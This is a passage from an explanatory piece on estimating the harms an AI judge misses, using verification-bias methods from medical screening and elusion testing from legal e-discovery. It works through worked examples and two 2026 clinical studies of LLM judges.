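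At the other extreme, assuming 100% sensitivity makes the estimated total equal the confirmed count. *Newborn Screening Protocols and Positive Predictive Value for Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia*, a study of US programmes that screen babies for a hormonal disorder, assumed no false negatives because nobody had followed up the negative screens. It correctly describes the resulting prevalence as a lower bound.

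In practice, the sensitivity is itself an estimate. If a judge caught 40 of 50 known harms in an earlier test, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 66% to 90%. If 40 harms were then confirmed in a new collection, the estimated total would be between 44 and 60, without allowing for chance variation in that collection. Thomas and colleagues provide a Bayesian version for this problem, which replaces the single values for sensitivity and specificity with probability distributions based on earlier studies. They especially recommend it for Scenario 2.

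### What a sensitivity of 50% is worth

The method is most attractive when the experts confirm no harm. Suppose they check every flag from 100,000 outputs and dismiss them all. By the rule of three, harms that the judge catches occur at a rate of at most about 3 in 100,000. If the judge catches at least half of all harms, the total rate is at most about 6 in 100,000. If the experts instead checked a sample of 1,000 unflagged outputs and found no harm, the bound would be about 300 in 100,000, fifty times as high.

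The bound of 6 applies to the source of the outputs, so it also covers future traffic of the same kind. For the 100,000 audited outputs alone, the bound is four harms. If there were five, a judge that catches half of harms would miss all of them only about 3% of the time.

To get a bound of 6 in 100,000 by random sampling, experts would have to read 50,000 outputs and find no harm, so assuming a sensitivity of 50% spares them a lot of reading. Even if that assumption is far off, the bound from checking the flags, with no confirmed harms, is lower than the bound from 1,000 clean outputs as long as the judge's sensitivity is above 1%.

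A collection with no confirmed harms gives no evidence that the judge works on this material, because a judge that cannot detect the harm in question would produce the same result. The clean sample gives a much weaker bound on the harm rate, but that bound holds even if the judge cannot detect the harm.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's misses are independent. If one user writes fifty conversations in the same private code, the judge may miss all fifty for the same reason, and the bound would be far too low.

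### The sensitivity must carry over

Dividing by a borrowed sensitivity assumes that the judge catches the same share of harms here as it did where its sensitivity was measured. That share can differ even if the judge has not changed. HIV tests, for example, can miss recent infections because the body has not yet produced enough of what the test detects. Ontario's system records tests within 90 days of a possible exposure as a separate category. A clinic whose patients come in soon after exposure will miss a larger share of infections than a clinic whose patients were infected longer ago, even if both use the same test.

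The equivalent for an AI judge is a change in the mix of harms. Suppose a judge catches 95% of overt harms and 20% of subtle ones. If 80% of the harms in the validation set are overt, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but it falls to 35% in real traffic if only 20% of the harms there are overt. If reviewers then confirmed 40 harms in real traffic, the total would be about 114, but an evaluator who used the validation figure would report 50.

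The evaluator can correct this by breaking down the validation results by type of harm, if the data allow it. In the example, about 22 of the 40 confirmed harms would be overt and 18 subtle. Dividing the first number by 95% and the second by 20% gives about 23 and 91, which add up to the correct total. The carry-over assumption then applies to each type separately, which is easier to believe. But this does not help with a type the judge never catches, since there would be no confirmed cases to divide.

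For *A prevalence study of Autism Spectrum Disorder in Russia*, Talantseva, Romanova and colleagues (2026) planned to assess some of the schoolchildren who screened negative on a parent questionnaire, but problems with time, funding and organisation prevented this. They assessed only children who screened positive, and took a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 75% from published studies. Their correction for screening errors raised the estimated prevalence from 15.9 to 22.2 per 1,000. Dividing 15.9 by 0.85 gives only 18.7, so the rest of the increase must come from other parts of their model, which also uses the specificity and allows for errors in the clinical diagnoses.

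The researchers varied the assumed sensitivity from 80% to 95% and found that the result hardly changed, but this helps only if the true sensitivity lies in that range. No large study had validated the Russian version of the questionnaire, and nobody checked the children who screened negative. If the questionnaire's sensitivity among these children were 50%, simple division would give a rate of about 32 per 1,000. The study also fell well short of checking every flag, because only 25.6% of eligible children took part in the diagnostic phase, and those with higher questionnaire scores were more likely to take part.

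### Why the confirmed flags cannot supply the sensitivity

Sensitivity calculated from the flags alone is always 100%, because the judge caught every harm among them, so an evaluator cannot use it in place of a borrowed estimate.

Reading a few unflagged items helps only if the calculation accounts for the small share that were read. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example of 500 patients scanned for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan catches 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%.

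This figure is too high because most patients with normal scans, including those with missed cancers, never had a biopsy. Researchers call this error *verification bias*. They correct it by scaling the biopsy results in each group up to the whole group. If two thirds of the abnormal scans indicate cancer, the 100 patients with abnormal scans have about 67 cancers. If one in eight normal scans misses a cancer, the other 400 patients have 50. The corrected sensitivity is 67 in 117, or 57%. An evaluator with 40 confirmed harms would estimate a total of 44 using the uncorrected sensitivity and 70 using the corrected one.

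The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. The corrected sensitivity also depends heavily on a few cases. If the 40 biopsies had found two missed cancers instead of five, it would be 77%. It would be 87% with one missed cancer and 100% with none.

Cronin and Vickers found the same fragility in published work. A study of a test for human papillomavirus, with 435 participants, reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but a single false negative would have lowered it to 70%. The estimate was more stable in a study of heart scans with 14,273 patients, which found 32 false negatives and had a sensitivity of 65%. Finding 25 false negatives would have raised that only to 68%, and finding 40 would have lowered it to 62%.

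Having experts read more items helps only insofar as they find more misses. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 people and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the test's overall accuracy. When 10% of the people had the definitive test, these intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. This rose to 93% when 60% had it, but fell to 67% when the researchers chose the 60% to include almost no false negatives.

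Some surveys check people who screened negative as well as people who screened positive. *The impact of imperfect screening tools on measuring the prevalence of epilepsy* describes a survey in Burkina Faso that screened for epilepsy and severe headaches. A physician examined 609 of the 669 people who had screened positive and 231 who had screened negative. Examining the second group gives local evidence about the cases that screening missed, so the researchers need not assume that a figure from another country applies.

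Dividing the number of confirmed harms by a sensitivity estimated from a sample of unflagged outputs adds no information to that sample. Suppose experts read 1,000 unflagged outputs from the invented collection and find one harm. This suggests about 99 misses among all the unflagged outputs. Adding the 40 confirmed harms gives a total of 139 and a sensitivity of 40 in 139, or 29%. Dividing 40 by that sensitivity gives 139 again. A sensitivity estimate can tighten the bound only if it uses evidence from outside the audit.

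### When the experts also make mistakes

Even a careful validation study measures sensitivity against a reference that may be wrong. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, calculates which sensitivities and specificities remain possible when it is. This approach is called *partial identification* because the data narrow the answer only to a range.

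In one of his examples, the reference test is 90% sensitive and 90% specific. The new test and the reference are both positive in 45% of people and both negative in 45%. Only the new test is positive in 5%, and only the reference is positive in another 5%. If we treat the reference as perfect, the new test's sensitivity is 45 out of 50, or 90%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from 80% to 100%.

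Counting 1,000 people shows why. The figures imply that 500 are ill, and the reference catches 450 of them. Fifty people test positive only on the new test, and another 50 only on the reference. In the best case for the new test, it is right about all 100 and catches all 500 ill people. In the worst case, it is wrong about all 100, so it misses the 50 ill people whom only the reference caught and the 50 whom neither test caught. It then catches 400 of 500, or 80%.

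The answer depends on whether the two tests tend to make the same errors. If their errors are independent, the numbers in this example are possible only if the new test is perfect. But tests that use the same kind of sample often fail on the same people. Obradović therefore considers a "tendency to wrongly agree", which means that when the reference test is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to repeat the error as to avoid it. If this holds for ill people, the range narrows to 80–95%. If it also holds for healthy people, the upper end falls to 90%.

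He applied the method to a rapid COVID-19 test that researchers had compared with laboratory PCR tests, which can also miss infections. The rapid test's false-negative rate could be up to 3.17 times the frequently cited figure for people with symptoms and up to 4.59 times for people without.

An AI judge and a human expert can also wrongly agree, for instance when both overlook coded language or mistake a confident but dangerous answer for a sound one. Validation against expert labels would then overstate the judge's sensitivity. In the positives-only design, 40 confirmed harms give an estimated total of 40 to 50 if the judge's true sensitivity is between 80% and 100%.

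If nobody checks the positives, the range for specificity matters too. In Obradović's example, the possible values of sensitivity and specificity come in pairs, from 80% for both to 100% for both. If 30% of a new population tested positive, these pairs would give a prevalence between about 17% and 30%. Varying the two separately would widen the range to between 12.5% and 37.5%, because it would include combinations inconsistent with the data.

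Expert errors affect the count of confirmed harms as well as the measured sensitivity. *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* addresses a similar pair of problems in tuberculosis surveys, where confirmatory tests miss some cases and many participants never receive them. Suppose a judge truly catches 80% of harms, while experts recognise 90% of all harms and never confirm a harmless item. Both would then catch between 70% and 80% of harms, depending on how much their errors overlap. If 40 harms were confirmed, the total would be between 50 and 57.

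The overlap does not matter in one case, when the evaluator defines harm as whatever the experts would call harmful and the same kind of expert labels the validation set and checks the flags. Dividing the confirmed harms by the judge's measured sensitivity then estimates how many items those experts would call harmful if they read the whole collection, provided the sensitivity carries over. Suppose there are 50 harms, of which experts would recognise 45, and the judge flags 40 of those 45. Its sensitivity against the expert labels is 89%, and 40 divided by 89% is 45, which is the right answer under that definition. The estimate omits the other five harms, and having the same experts read more of the unflagged pool would not add them.

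## Legal document review: sampling the documents nobody read

Lawyers can check for their own misses more easily than HIV programmes can, because reading a document that a search did not return takes only their time.

In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a large company may hold millions of emails and files. The side handing over documents, called the producing party, cannot read them all. It selects part of the collection using keywords or *technology-assisted review*, in which software learns from documents that lawyers have labelled and picks out similar ones. Lawyers then usually read everything selected and hand over what is relevant, except privileged documents such as legal advice. They presume that the unselected documents, called the *null set*, are irrelevant. The selection corresponds to an AI judge's flags, the lawyers' reading to adjudication,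 and the null set to the unflagged pool.

Lawyers are bad at guessing how much a search has missed. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average they had found 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, so the search would have looked good to anyone who read only those documents.

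### How the elusion test works

The elusion test replaces the guess with a count:

1. Count the documents in the null set.
2. Draw a random sample from it.
3. Have a lawyer read every sampled document and decide whether it is relevant.
4. Divide the number of relevant documents by the sample size. This is the elusion rate.
5. Multiply the rate by the size of the null set to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed.

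Suppose the null set holds 1,000,000 documents and a lawyer finds 12 relevant ones in a sample of 2,400. The elusion rate is 0.5%, so the search missed about 5,000 relevant documents. The producing party hands over the 12, and the two sides discuss whether to search further.

### Two court orders

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc.* (2018), a case about the price of a drug for infants with a rare seizure disorder, the two sides agreed to search for relevant documents by keyword. The plaintiffs also wanted the defendants to sample the documents that matched no keyword. The defendants offered only to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs had reason to believe documents were missing. Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston, of the federal court for the Northern District of Illinois, ordered the sample.

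Under the federal rules, a lawyer who signs a disclosure certifies that it is complete after a reasonable inquiry. Johnston found that sampling the null set was part of such an inquiry, whether software or keywords had selected the documents. The burden of sampling also had to be proportionate. The potential damages were huge, the main defendant was a large company that held most of the evidence, and the defendants had offered no proof that sampling would be expensive. Johnston wanted disclosure to be reasonable, not perfect. If the sample turned up relevant documents, he would weigh costs and benefits again before ordering another search.

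The order sets a confidence level of 95% and a margin of error of 2%, but not how many documents to sample. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* (2018), a blog post on the case, gives a sample size of about 2,400, the number needed to estimate a share of 50% to within two percentage points.

The second case, *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, was a patent dispute over fans. Favro (2023), a lawyer whom the court appointed as special master to settle disputes over documents, reviewed a test that Deal Genius had run on its own emails. The null set contained 590,706 documents, including some that reviewers had read and rejected. Deal Genius sampled 2,397 of them and found 2 relevant ones, an elusion rate of 0.08%.

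O2COOL then proposed a new search combining the words "neck" and "fan" with the names of two people. It returned 28 documents from the null set, none of which had been in the sample, and Deal Genius judged all 28 relevant. Favro concluded that the low elusion rate might be misleading and ordered Deal Genius to review 50 more documents, which a broader version of the search had returned.

His order was sensible, but the 28 documents are no evidence that the sample was faulty. A random sample of this size would miss any particular 28 documents about 89% of the time. The two relevant documents in the sample were only 0.08% of it. That rate looks small, but it already implied about 490 relevant documents in the null set, with a 95% interval from about 60 to 1,780, and the 28 fit easily within that estimate.

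Favro also noted that Deal Genius had exported the entire mailboxes of two people, so the null set might include hundreds of thousands of emails outside the scope of the case. Such emails lower the elusion rate without reducing the number of missed documents, and they make the estimate less precise. Each relevant document in the sample represented 246 in the null set, but would have represented 123 if Deal Genius had first removed half the null set as out of scope. An AI audit has the same problem if it includes many outputs in which the harm could not occur.

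### A low elusion rate can hide poor recall

An elusion rate means little without the number of relevant documents the search found. In the table, a search leaves 1,000,000 documents unread at an elusion rate of 0.5%, so it misses 5,000 relevant ones. Its recall, or sensitivity, depends on how many relevant documents it found.

| Relevant documents found | Relevant documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|
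| 500 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 45,000 | 5,000 | 90% |

Dimm (2017), in *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing*, gives the general relation. Write E for the elusion rate, R for recall and ρ for the share of all documents that are relevant. If the search selects only a small part of the collection, then approximately

E = ρ × (1 − R).

A low elusion rate may mean only that relevant documents are rare. *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown* (2018), a note on the Rockford case by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, therefore advises lawyers to compare the rate with the share of relevant documents in the whole collection. It adds that the rate does not show whether the missed documents matter.

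A fixed benchmark for elusion does not account for this relation. Favro mentions that parties may agree to stop searching when elusion falls below, say, 2%. In the Deal Genius null set, 2% would be about 11,800 documents, while the production being checked contained only 54. Deal Genius had earlier handed over well over 2,000 other documents, and recall depends heavily on whether they count. With about 490 documents missed, recall would be about 10% if only the 54 count as found, and about 80% if 2,000 of the earlier documents count too.

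The margin of error in the Rockford order is just as easy to misread. Two percentage points of 1,000,000 documents is 20,000, four times the number of missed documents in the example. Grossman and Cormack call it a fallacy to treat such a sample as accurate to within 2% of the quantity of interest. When few documents are relevant, the interval is much narrower than two points but still wide relative to the count. Finding 12 relevant documents among 2,400 gives a 95% interval of about 2,600 to 8,700 missed documents. If the search found exactly 5,000 relevant documents, its recall could be anywhere from 36% to 66%.

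### Why small samples look good

Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, studied how far a recall estimate can differ from the true value when lawyers sample both the selected and the unselected documents. In his main example, a search selects 2,000 documents, including 1,000 relevant ones, and leaves 100,000 documents, including 3,000 relevant ones, so true recall is 25%. If lawyers repeatedly sampled 100 documents from each part, their recall estimates would average 31%.

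The recall estimate is too high on average because undercounting the missed documents raises it more than overcounting them by the same amount lowers it. A sample of 100 unselected documents should contain about three relevant ones, which would give an estimated recall of 25%. If the sample contains only one, the estimate doubles to 50%, but if it contains five, the estimate falls only to about 17%. About 5% of the time, the sample contains none and the estimate is 100%.

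Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own searches a perverse incentive to sample less, since a smaller sample is less likely to include a missed document. For his example, the next table gives the lowest recall still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence, using the exact form of the rule of three. For simplicity, it assumes the lawyers know the search found 1,000 relevant documents.

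| Unselected documents sampled | Chance of finding none relevant | Estimated recall if none are relevant | Lowest compatible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 100% | 4% |
| 30 | 40% | 100% | 10% |
| 100 | 5% | 100% | 25% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 100% | 50% |

A lawyer who reports only the estimate has an incentive to read just ten documents. Reporting the lower limit removes that incentive, because the limit rises only as the clean sample grows.

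However, Webber found that the usual normal approximation, which treats the estimate's error as a bell curve, in many cases gives intervals that miss the true recall too often. It does worst when the sample from one part of the collection contains no relevant documents, because the estimated error for that part is then zero. He recommends a Bayesian method that starts with a broad probability distribution for the number of relevant documents in each of the two parts and updates both distributions with the samples. A computer then draws many pairs of numbers, one from each distribution, and calculates the recall for each pair. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. In his tests, these intervals contained the true recall about as often as they should.

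Another response is to accept a search only if the sample contains no relevant documents. Dimm shows that a sample large enough to make this test strict also makes it reject most good searches. Suppose 1% of documents are relevant and the parties want at most a 2.5% chance of accepting a search with recall below 70%. They would need a sample of about 1,200 documents with no relevant ones. A search with 80% recall would fail this test more than nine times in ten, and a search would need recall above 94% to be more likely to pass than fail. One borderline document can also decide the result, which puts pressure on the lawyer reading it.

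Dimm's alternative samples from the whole collection until it has 25 relevant documents. The search passes if it had found at least 24 of them and fails if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise, the sample grows in steps to as many as 400 relevant documents. This version is designed to separate recall above 80% from recall below 70%, with at most a 2.5% chance of error on either side. If 1% of documents are relevant, the first stage requires reading about 2,500 documents.

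When harm is rare, even the first stage requires too much reading. The hypothetical collection of 100,000 model outputs contains only 50 harms, so finding 25 by random sampling would mean reading about half of it. With harm this rare, an evaluator can often calculate an upper bound on the number of harms the judge missed, but is unlikely to measure the judge's sensitivity precisely by random sampling.

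### Relevant documents that reviewers rejected

The sample in the Rockford case covered only documents that matched no keyword, so it missed any relevant documents that the keywords had found but a reviewer had wrongly rejected. Grossman and Cormack therefore distinguish the recall of a search from *end-to-end recall*, the share of all relevant documents that the search finds and reviewers then recognise as relevant. If keywords find 70% of relevant documents and reviewers recognise 70% of those, end-to-end recall is 49%. Adding a software filter with 70% recall between the search and the review lowers it to 34%.

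The Deal Genius null set included the rejected documents, but this helps little if they are a tiny part of the pool. If reviewers reject 15,000 documents and the search leaves 1,000,000 unread, a random sample of 2,400 from the combined null set would include only about 35 rejected documents.

Grossman and Cormack instead sample each pile separately. They take 400 documents that reviewers marked relevant, 400 that reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software excluded. If keywords also excluded documents, they take 1,600 of those too. They adapted this protocol from an order Grossman wrote as special master in an antitrust case about broiler chickens. The next table applies it to the search with 1,000,000 unread documents. It assumes that 70% of the documents marked relevant and 10% of those rejected are in fact relevant, which are the rough shares Grossman and Cormack expect.

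| Pile | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read and handed over | 5,000 | 400 | 280 | 3,500 |
| Read and rejected | 15,000 | 400 | 40 | 1,500 |
| Never read | 1,000,000 | 1,600 | 8 | 5,000 |

End-to-end recall is 3,500 out of 10,000, or 35%. A lawyer who tested only the unread pile and trusted the reviewers about the other two would have reported 50%. The unread pile is still the largest source of uncertainty. The eight relevant documents found in its sample are compatible with about 2,200 to 9,800 misses, and that range alone means recall could be between 24% and 49%.

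The protocol also requires blinding. A lawyer who knows the case reads the samples in one shuffled stack, without knowing which pile a document came from, how an earlier reviewer marked it or how the software scored it. Otherwise the lawyer would expect the documents from the unread pile to be irrelevant. Dimm also argues for mixing the samples because a reviewer who sees almost nothing but irrelevant documents may start to overlook relevant ones or apply a different standard of relevance. If this happens in only one pile, it biases the comparison between piles.

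In an audit of an AI judge, the three piles are confirmed flags, dismissed flags and the unflagged pool. The first two are small enough to reread in full. For the invented collection, a second expert could read all 540 flagged outputs, mixed with 1,000 unflagged ones. This would cover the 500 dismissals, which a sample of the unflagged pool cannot check. It would also raise the share of harmful outputs in the stack from about 0.01% to at least 2.6%, giving the expert more reason to stay alert. The 40 confirmed harms would also test whether the second expert recognises harm the first one saw.

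### Do missed documents contain anything new?

Roitblat (2020) objects in *FOMO* to counting missed documents, arguing that lawyers want information and that the same information often appears in many documents. A search with 80% recall may therefore miss 20% of the relevant documents and still find every relevant topic.

Roitblat's main calculation assumes that a search has found 100,000 relevant documents and missed 25,000, and that each document has one topic. If a topic appears in none of the 100,000, the 95% upper bound on its frequency is about one in 33,000 relevant documents. A topic that common would have a 53% chance of appearing among the 25,000 missed documents. He multiplies this by the 5% chance that the search found none of it, and gets a 2.6% chance that the missed documents contain a new topic. At 60% recall, the figure is 4.3%. *Probably Reasonable Search in eDiscovery*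 (2022) goes further, claiming 95% confidence that a search with only 50% recall misses no significant unique information.

The low figure depends on the frequency that Roitblat assigned to the topic. At one in 33,000, the topic would appear in about four of the 125,000 relevant documents, and a search with 80% recall is unlikely to miss them all. If the information is in a single document, and the search misses documents at random, the chance of missing it is 20%. The calculation also covers only one topic, and in a case with many rare topics, the search is more likely to miss at least one.

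Roitblat tested the idea on 1,676 short statements that other researchers had labelled as microaggressions, which a topic model sorted into 100 topics. His classifier found 81% of the statements and missed 318, but the ones it found covered all 100 topics. A second method, which imitated the order in which legal software presents documents to reviewers, gave the same result. However, even the rarest topic had about four statements. In another test, on almost 12 million web pages in 64 categories, he shuffled the pages 2,000 times. In 95% of the shuffles, the first 18.4% of the pages contained every category. The rarest category had about 17 pages, so the test shows that random sampling soon finds categories of that size, but not whether it would find a fact that appears only once.

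Real searches do not miss documents at random either. A keyword search can miss every document on a topic if the people involved used words other than the search terms. Roitblat argues, however, that the software processes only words, so the order in which it finds documents should be only weakly related to the facts in them. Grossman and Cormack warn that a review that systematically excludes a small group of unusual but important documents is deficient, whatever its recall. The e-Discovery Team post agrees with Roitblat that most missed documents repeat familiar material, but under its standard a search still fails if the sample contains one highly relevant document.

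The two sides also interpret the Blair and Maron experiment differently. Roitblat takes the lawyers' satisfaction with their results as a sign that 20% recall can be enough. But the lawyers were satisfied because they believed they had found more than 75% of the relevant documents, so the experiment doesn't show they would have accepted 20%.

The redundancy argument fails for a harm rate even if all its assumptions hold. A second email about the same meeting may add nothing to a lawsuit, but a harm rate has to count every user a chatbot harms, including those harmed in the same way. The ten harms that the judge missed in the invented collection therefore count in full, even if each closely resembles one of the 40 that experts confirmed.

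The argument is more useful to a developer who wants to know what kinds of harm a model causes. If a judge with 80% sensitivity misses harms at random, it has a 0.03% chance of missing every example of a kind that occurs five times, and a 20% chance of missing a kind that occurs once. A judge that cannot recognise a kind of harm will miss it however often it occurs.

To find such a group, Grossman and Cormack recommend supplementing the random sample with targeted searches of the null set for documents that the first search might have missed. In the Deal Genius case, O2COOL's search found 28 documents, all relevant, while the random sample of 2,397 documents contained 2 relevant ones. But only the random sample showed that hundreds more relevant documents probably remained in the null set.

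## Two clinical studies that test the judge and the experts

An audit that checks every flag and samples the unflagged pool still relies on its human reviewers. Two medical studies from the summer of 2026 compared an AI judge with human reviewers, and in the first, one of the reviewers was unreliable.

### Three sets of answers for three physicians

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) examines unsafe overconfidence in language models that answer clinical questions. An answer counts as unsafe if it gives a definite diagnosis or treatment plan based on too little information, without expressing uncertainty or requesting what is missing. Four models answered the same questions under a standard prompt and under a prompt that told them to weigh the evidence first. The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, classified 49.3% of answers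 as unsafe under the standard prompt and 24.7% under the evidence prompt, a fall of 24.7 percentage points, calculated before rounding.

With a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, the fall was only 13.1 points. Of the 3,534 answers that both judges scored, GPT-5.4-nano called 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet called safe, and the reverse happened only 15 times. Three physicians then rated three sets of answers without knowing which model had written each answer, which prompt the model had received or how either judge had scored the answer.

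| Set | Answers | How Afrasyab chose them | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | 120 | Balanced across models and prompts | Judge called 44% unsafe, physician majority 6.7% |
| Adjudication | 90 | Many answers on which the two judges disagreed | Physicians sided with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers they could judge |
| Enriched | 72 | By type of case and prompt, ignoring both judges | Judge flagged all 6 answers that the majority called unsafe |

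In the validation set, 6.7% is eight answers and 44% is about 53. The judge flagged all eight, so its sensitivity was 100%, but only eight of its roughly 53 flags were correct, a precision of 15%.

The adjudication set shows that most of the disputed flags were false alarms. If the 46 disputed answers were a random sample of the 1,147, up to about 72 of the 1,147 (6.3%) could still be unsafe. Another 21 of the 90 answers were dropped because they were cut off or otherwise impossible to judge. A disproportionate share of these were answers that both judges had called unsafe, where real harm was most likely.

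### Enriching a sample without using the judge

The first two sets were poorly suited to measuring sensitivity because they contained few unsafe answers and Afrasyab had built them around the judge's labels. Building a set this way can cause verification bias, as in the cancer scan example. If answers that the judge missed are less likely to enter the set, the judge's sensitivity looks too high.

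Afrasyab chose the third set by features that make unsafe answers more common. The cases lacked information, and some prompts told the model to commit to a definite answer. Choosing answers this way doesn't distort the estimate of the judge's sensitivity, however strongly it favours unsafe answers, as long as it doesn't favour the unsafe answers that the judge catches over the ones it misses. If half of 120 answers chosen this way were unsafe, a judge with a sensitivity of 60% would flag about 36 of the 60, so the set would give the correct sensitivity.

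The physicians could judge 66 of the 72 answers, and the majority called six unsafe. The judge had flagged all six, a sensitivity of 100% (95% interval 61% to 100%). The Ash audit also had six out of six but used an exact method, which gave a lower limit of 54.1%. If one physician's vote is enough to count an answer as unsafe, the judge caught seven of eight, or 88% (95% interval 53% to 98%). It also flagged 27 of the 60 answers that the majority called safe, a specificity of 55%.

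Raising the lower limit to 90% by the exact method would take 35 unsafe answers, all of them flagged. Physicians would have to judge about 385 answers to find that many at the enriched set's rate of 9.1%, and about 70,000 at the 0.05% harm rate of the invented collection of 100,000 outputs.

Enrichment can still mislead if it selects harms that are easy to recognise. Of the eight answers that at least one physician called unsafe, seven came from prompts that forced the model to commit and only one came from an ordinary prompt. The result therefore mostly shows how well the judge detects overconfidence that the prompt demanded. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar problem in studies that recruit patients separately from healthy controls. The patients tend to be the sickest, so the test looks more sensitive than it is. Lijmer and colleagues reviewed 184 studies and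 found that such designs tended to overestimate a test's performance threefold.

The precision measured on an enriched set does not carry over to the population either. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* makes this point about studies that sample cases and controls separately, because the proportion of cases no longer matches the population's. Afrasyab's judge, with 100% sensitivity and 55% specificity, has a precision of 18% when 9.1% of answers are unsafe. If 1% were unsafe, its precision would be about 2%.

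### The physician who called 79 of 90 answers unsafe

One of the three physicians called 87.8% of the adjudication set unsafe, after calling only 5.8% of the validation set unsafe. This physician gave nearly identical rationales for 79 of the 90 answers in the adjudication set and marked none as cut off, while the other two marked 17 and 19. Afrasyab excluded this physician's ratings from the analysis but kept them in the study's data with an explanation.

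Excluding a reviewer after seeing the results is risky, because an evaluator could drop whoever found the most harm. Here the exclusion also favoured the paper's main finding that the judge flags too much. But the copied rationales and the unnoticed cut-off answers are good reasons to exclude the third physician whatever the finding, and the other two agreed on 97.1% of the answers they could judge. A majority vote would have overruled the third physician on nearly all of them.

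An audit with only this reviewer would have lacked that protection. The next table applies the two rates to the invented collection's 540 flags, 40 of which are truly harmful.

| Reviewer | Confirmed harms | Confirmed harm rate | Upper bound with 1,000 clean unflagged outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 40 | 0.04% | 338 |
| Confirms 5.8% of flags | 31 | 0.03% | 329 |
| Confirms 87.8% of flags | 474 | 0.47% | 772 |

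The collection contains 50 harms, so the last reviewer's count is more than nine times the true number. Checking every flag was supposed to guarantee only that the true number of harms is at least the confirmed number, and this count violates that guarantee.

Smaller errors are harder to notice and can still distort the count. Write a for the share of harmful flags that the expert confirms and b for the share of harmless flags that the expert wrongly confirms. The expected count is then

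confirmed harms = 40 × a + 500 × b.

An expert with a = 90% and b = 5% would confirm 61 flags, 36 of them on harmful outputs and 25 on harmless ones. Because the flagged set has 12.5 harmless outputs for every harmful one, wrongly confirming 0.8% of the harmless outputs cancels out wrongly dismissing 10% of the harmful ones.

The false harms left after adjudication are therefore the judge's false alarms that the expert wrongly confirms, so the judge's specificity matters again. If the judge had raised 100 false alarms instead of 500, the same expert would have confirmed 5 false harms instead of 25. The judge still helps a great deal, because an expert who read the whole collection and wrongly confirmed 5% of the harmless outputs would report about 5,000 false harms.

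If a and b are known, the evaluator can correct the count by applying the Rogan-Gladen formula to the flags alone. For the expert above, (61 − 0.05 × 540) / (0.90 − 0.05) gives the correct count of 40. But the evaluator then has to estimate the expert's false-alarm rate precisely enough, which is the same problem as with the judge.

False confirmations distort the estimate more in the sample of the unflagged pool, where almost every output is harmless. If the expert wrongly confirmed only 1% of 1,000 such outputs as harmful, those ten errors would scale up to about 995 supposed misses in the whole pool.

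### Checking only the flags most likely to be wrong

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, trained a language model on 378,035 notes from family practices and tested whether it revealed patients' diagnoses. They prompted it with facts an outsider might know, such as a patient's name, date of birth and last appointment, and had it write a clinical note. GPT-5 judged whether the note disclosed one of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV and abortion, and quoted the passages supporting its verdict.

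An annotator who could not see these verdicts labelled a random sample of 300 notes, 50 for each diagnosis. The judge had called 51 of them positive, 19 of them wrongly. It missed none of the 32 real disclosures, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 89% to 100%. The other 249 notes contained no disclosures, which puts the false omission rate at no more than about 1.2%. These figures apply to an equal mix of the six diagnoses and to prompts with appointment details, the only kind in the sample.

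The errors were concentrated in one kind of verdict.

| Evidence the judge cited | Positive verdicts | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms alone | 18 | 15 | 17% |
| Anything more | 33 | 4 | 88% |
| All | 51 | 19 | 63% |

Ronaghi and colleagues therefore had an annotator review every positive verdict in the study that was based on symptoms alone: 1,084 among the model's notes and 186 among the labels recording which patients really had a diagnosis. The annotator changed 890 of the 1,084 (82%) and 118 of the 186 (63%) to negative. The 82% is almost exactly the rate expected from the sample, which suggests that the pattern found in 18 verdicts was not a fluke.

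This is a full check of one kind of flag, and it can save a lot of reading. In the sample of 300, the annotator could have removed 15 of the 19 errors by rereading only 18 of the 51 positive verdicts. That would leave 36 positives, 32 of them correct, so the count would be 12.5% too high instead of 59%.

However, an evaluator who checks only some of the flags no longer has a complete count. Flags of the unchecked kind were wrong in 4 of 33 cases (12%, 95% interval 3% to 28%). An audit with 1,000 such flags could report about 880 harms among them, but the true number could be anywhere from about 720 to 970. A larger random sample of the unchecked flags would narrow that range without requiring experts to read them all.

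The disagreement over symptoms was partly about definitions. The judge's prompt called for a positive verdict when a note attributed symptoms of the diagnosis to the patient, but the annotator counted a note as positive only if it asserted that the patient had the diagnosis. The judge was therefore following its instructions in at least some of the cases counted as errors. The stricter definition also fits poorly with the paper's own view that a note can reveal a diagnosis indirectly through symptoms. A more lenient annotator might have upheld many of the 890 verdicts.

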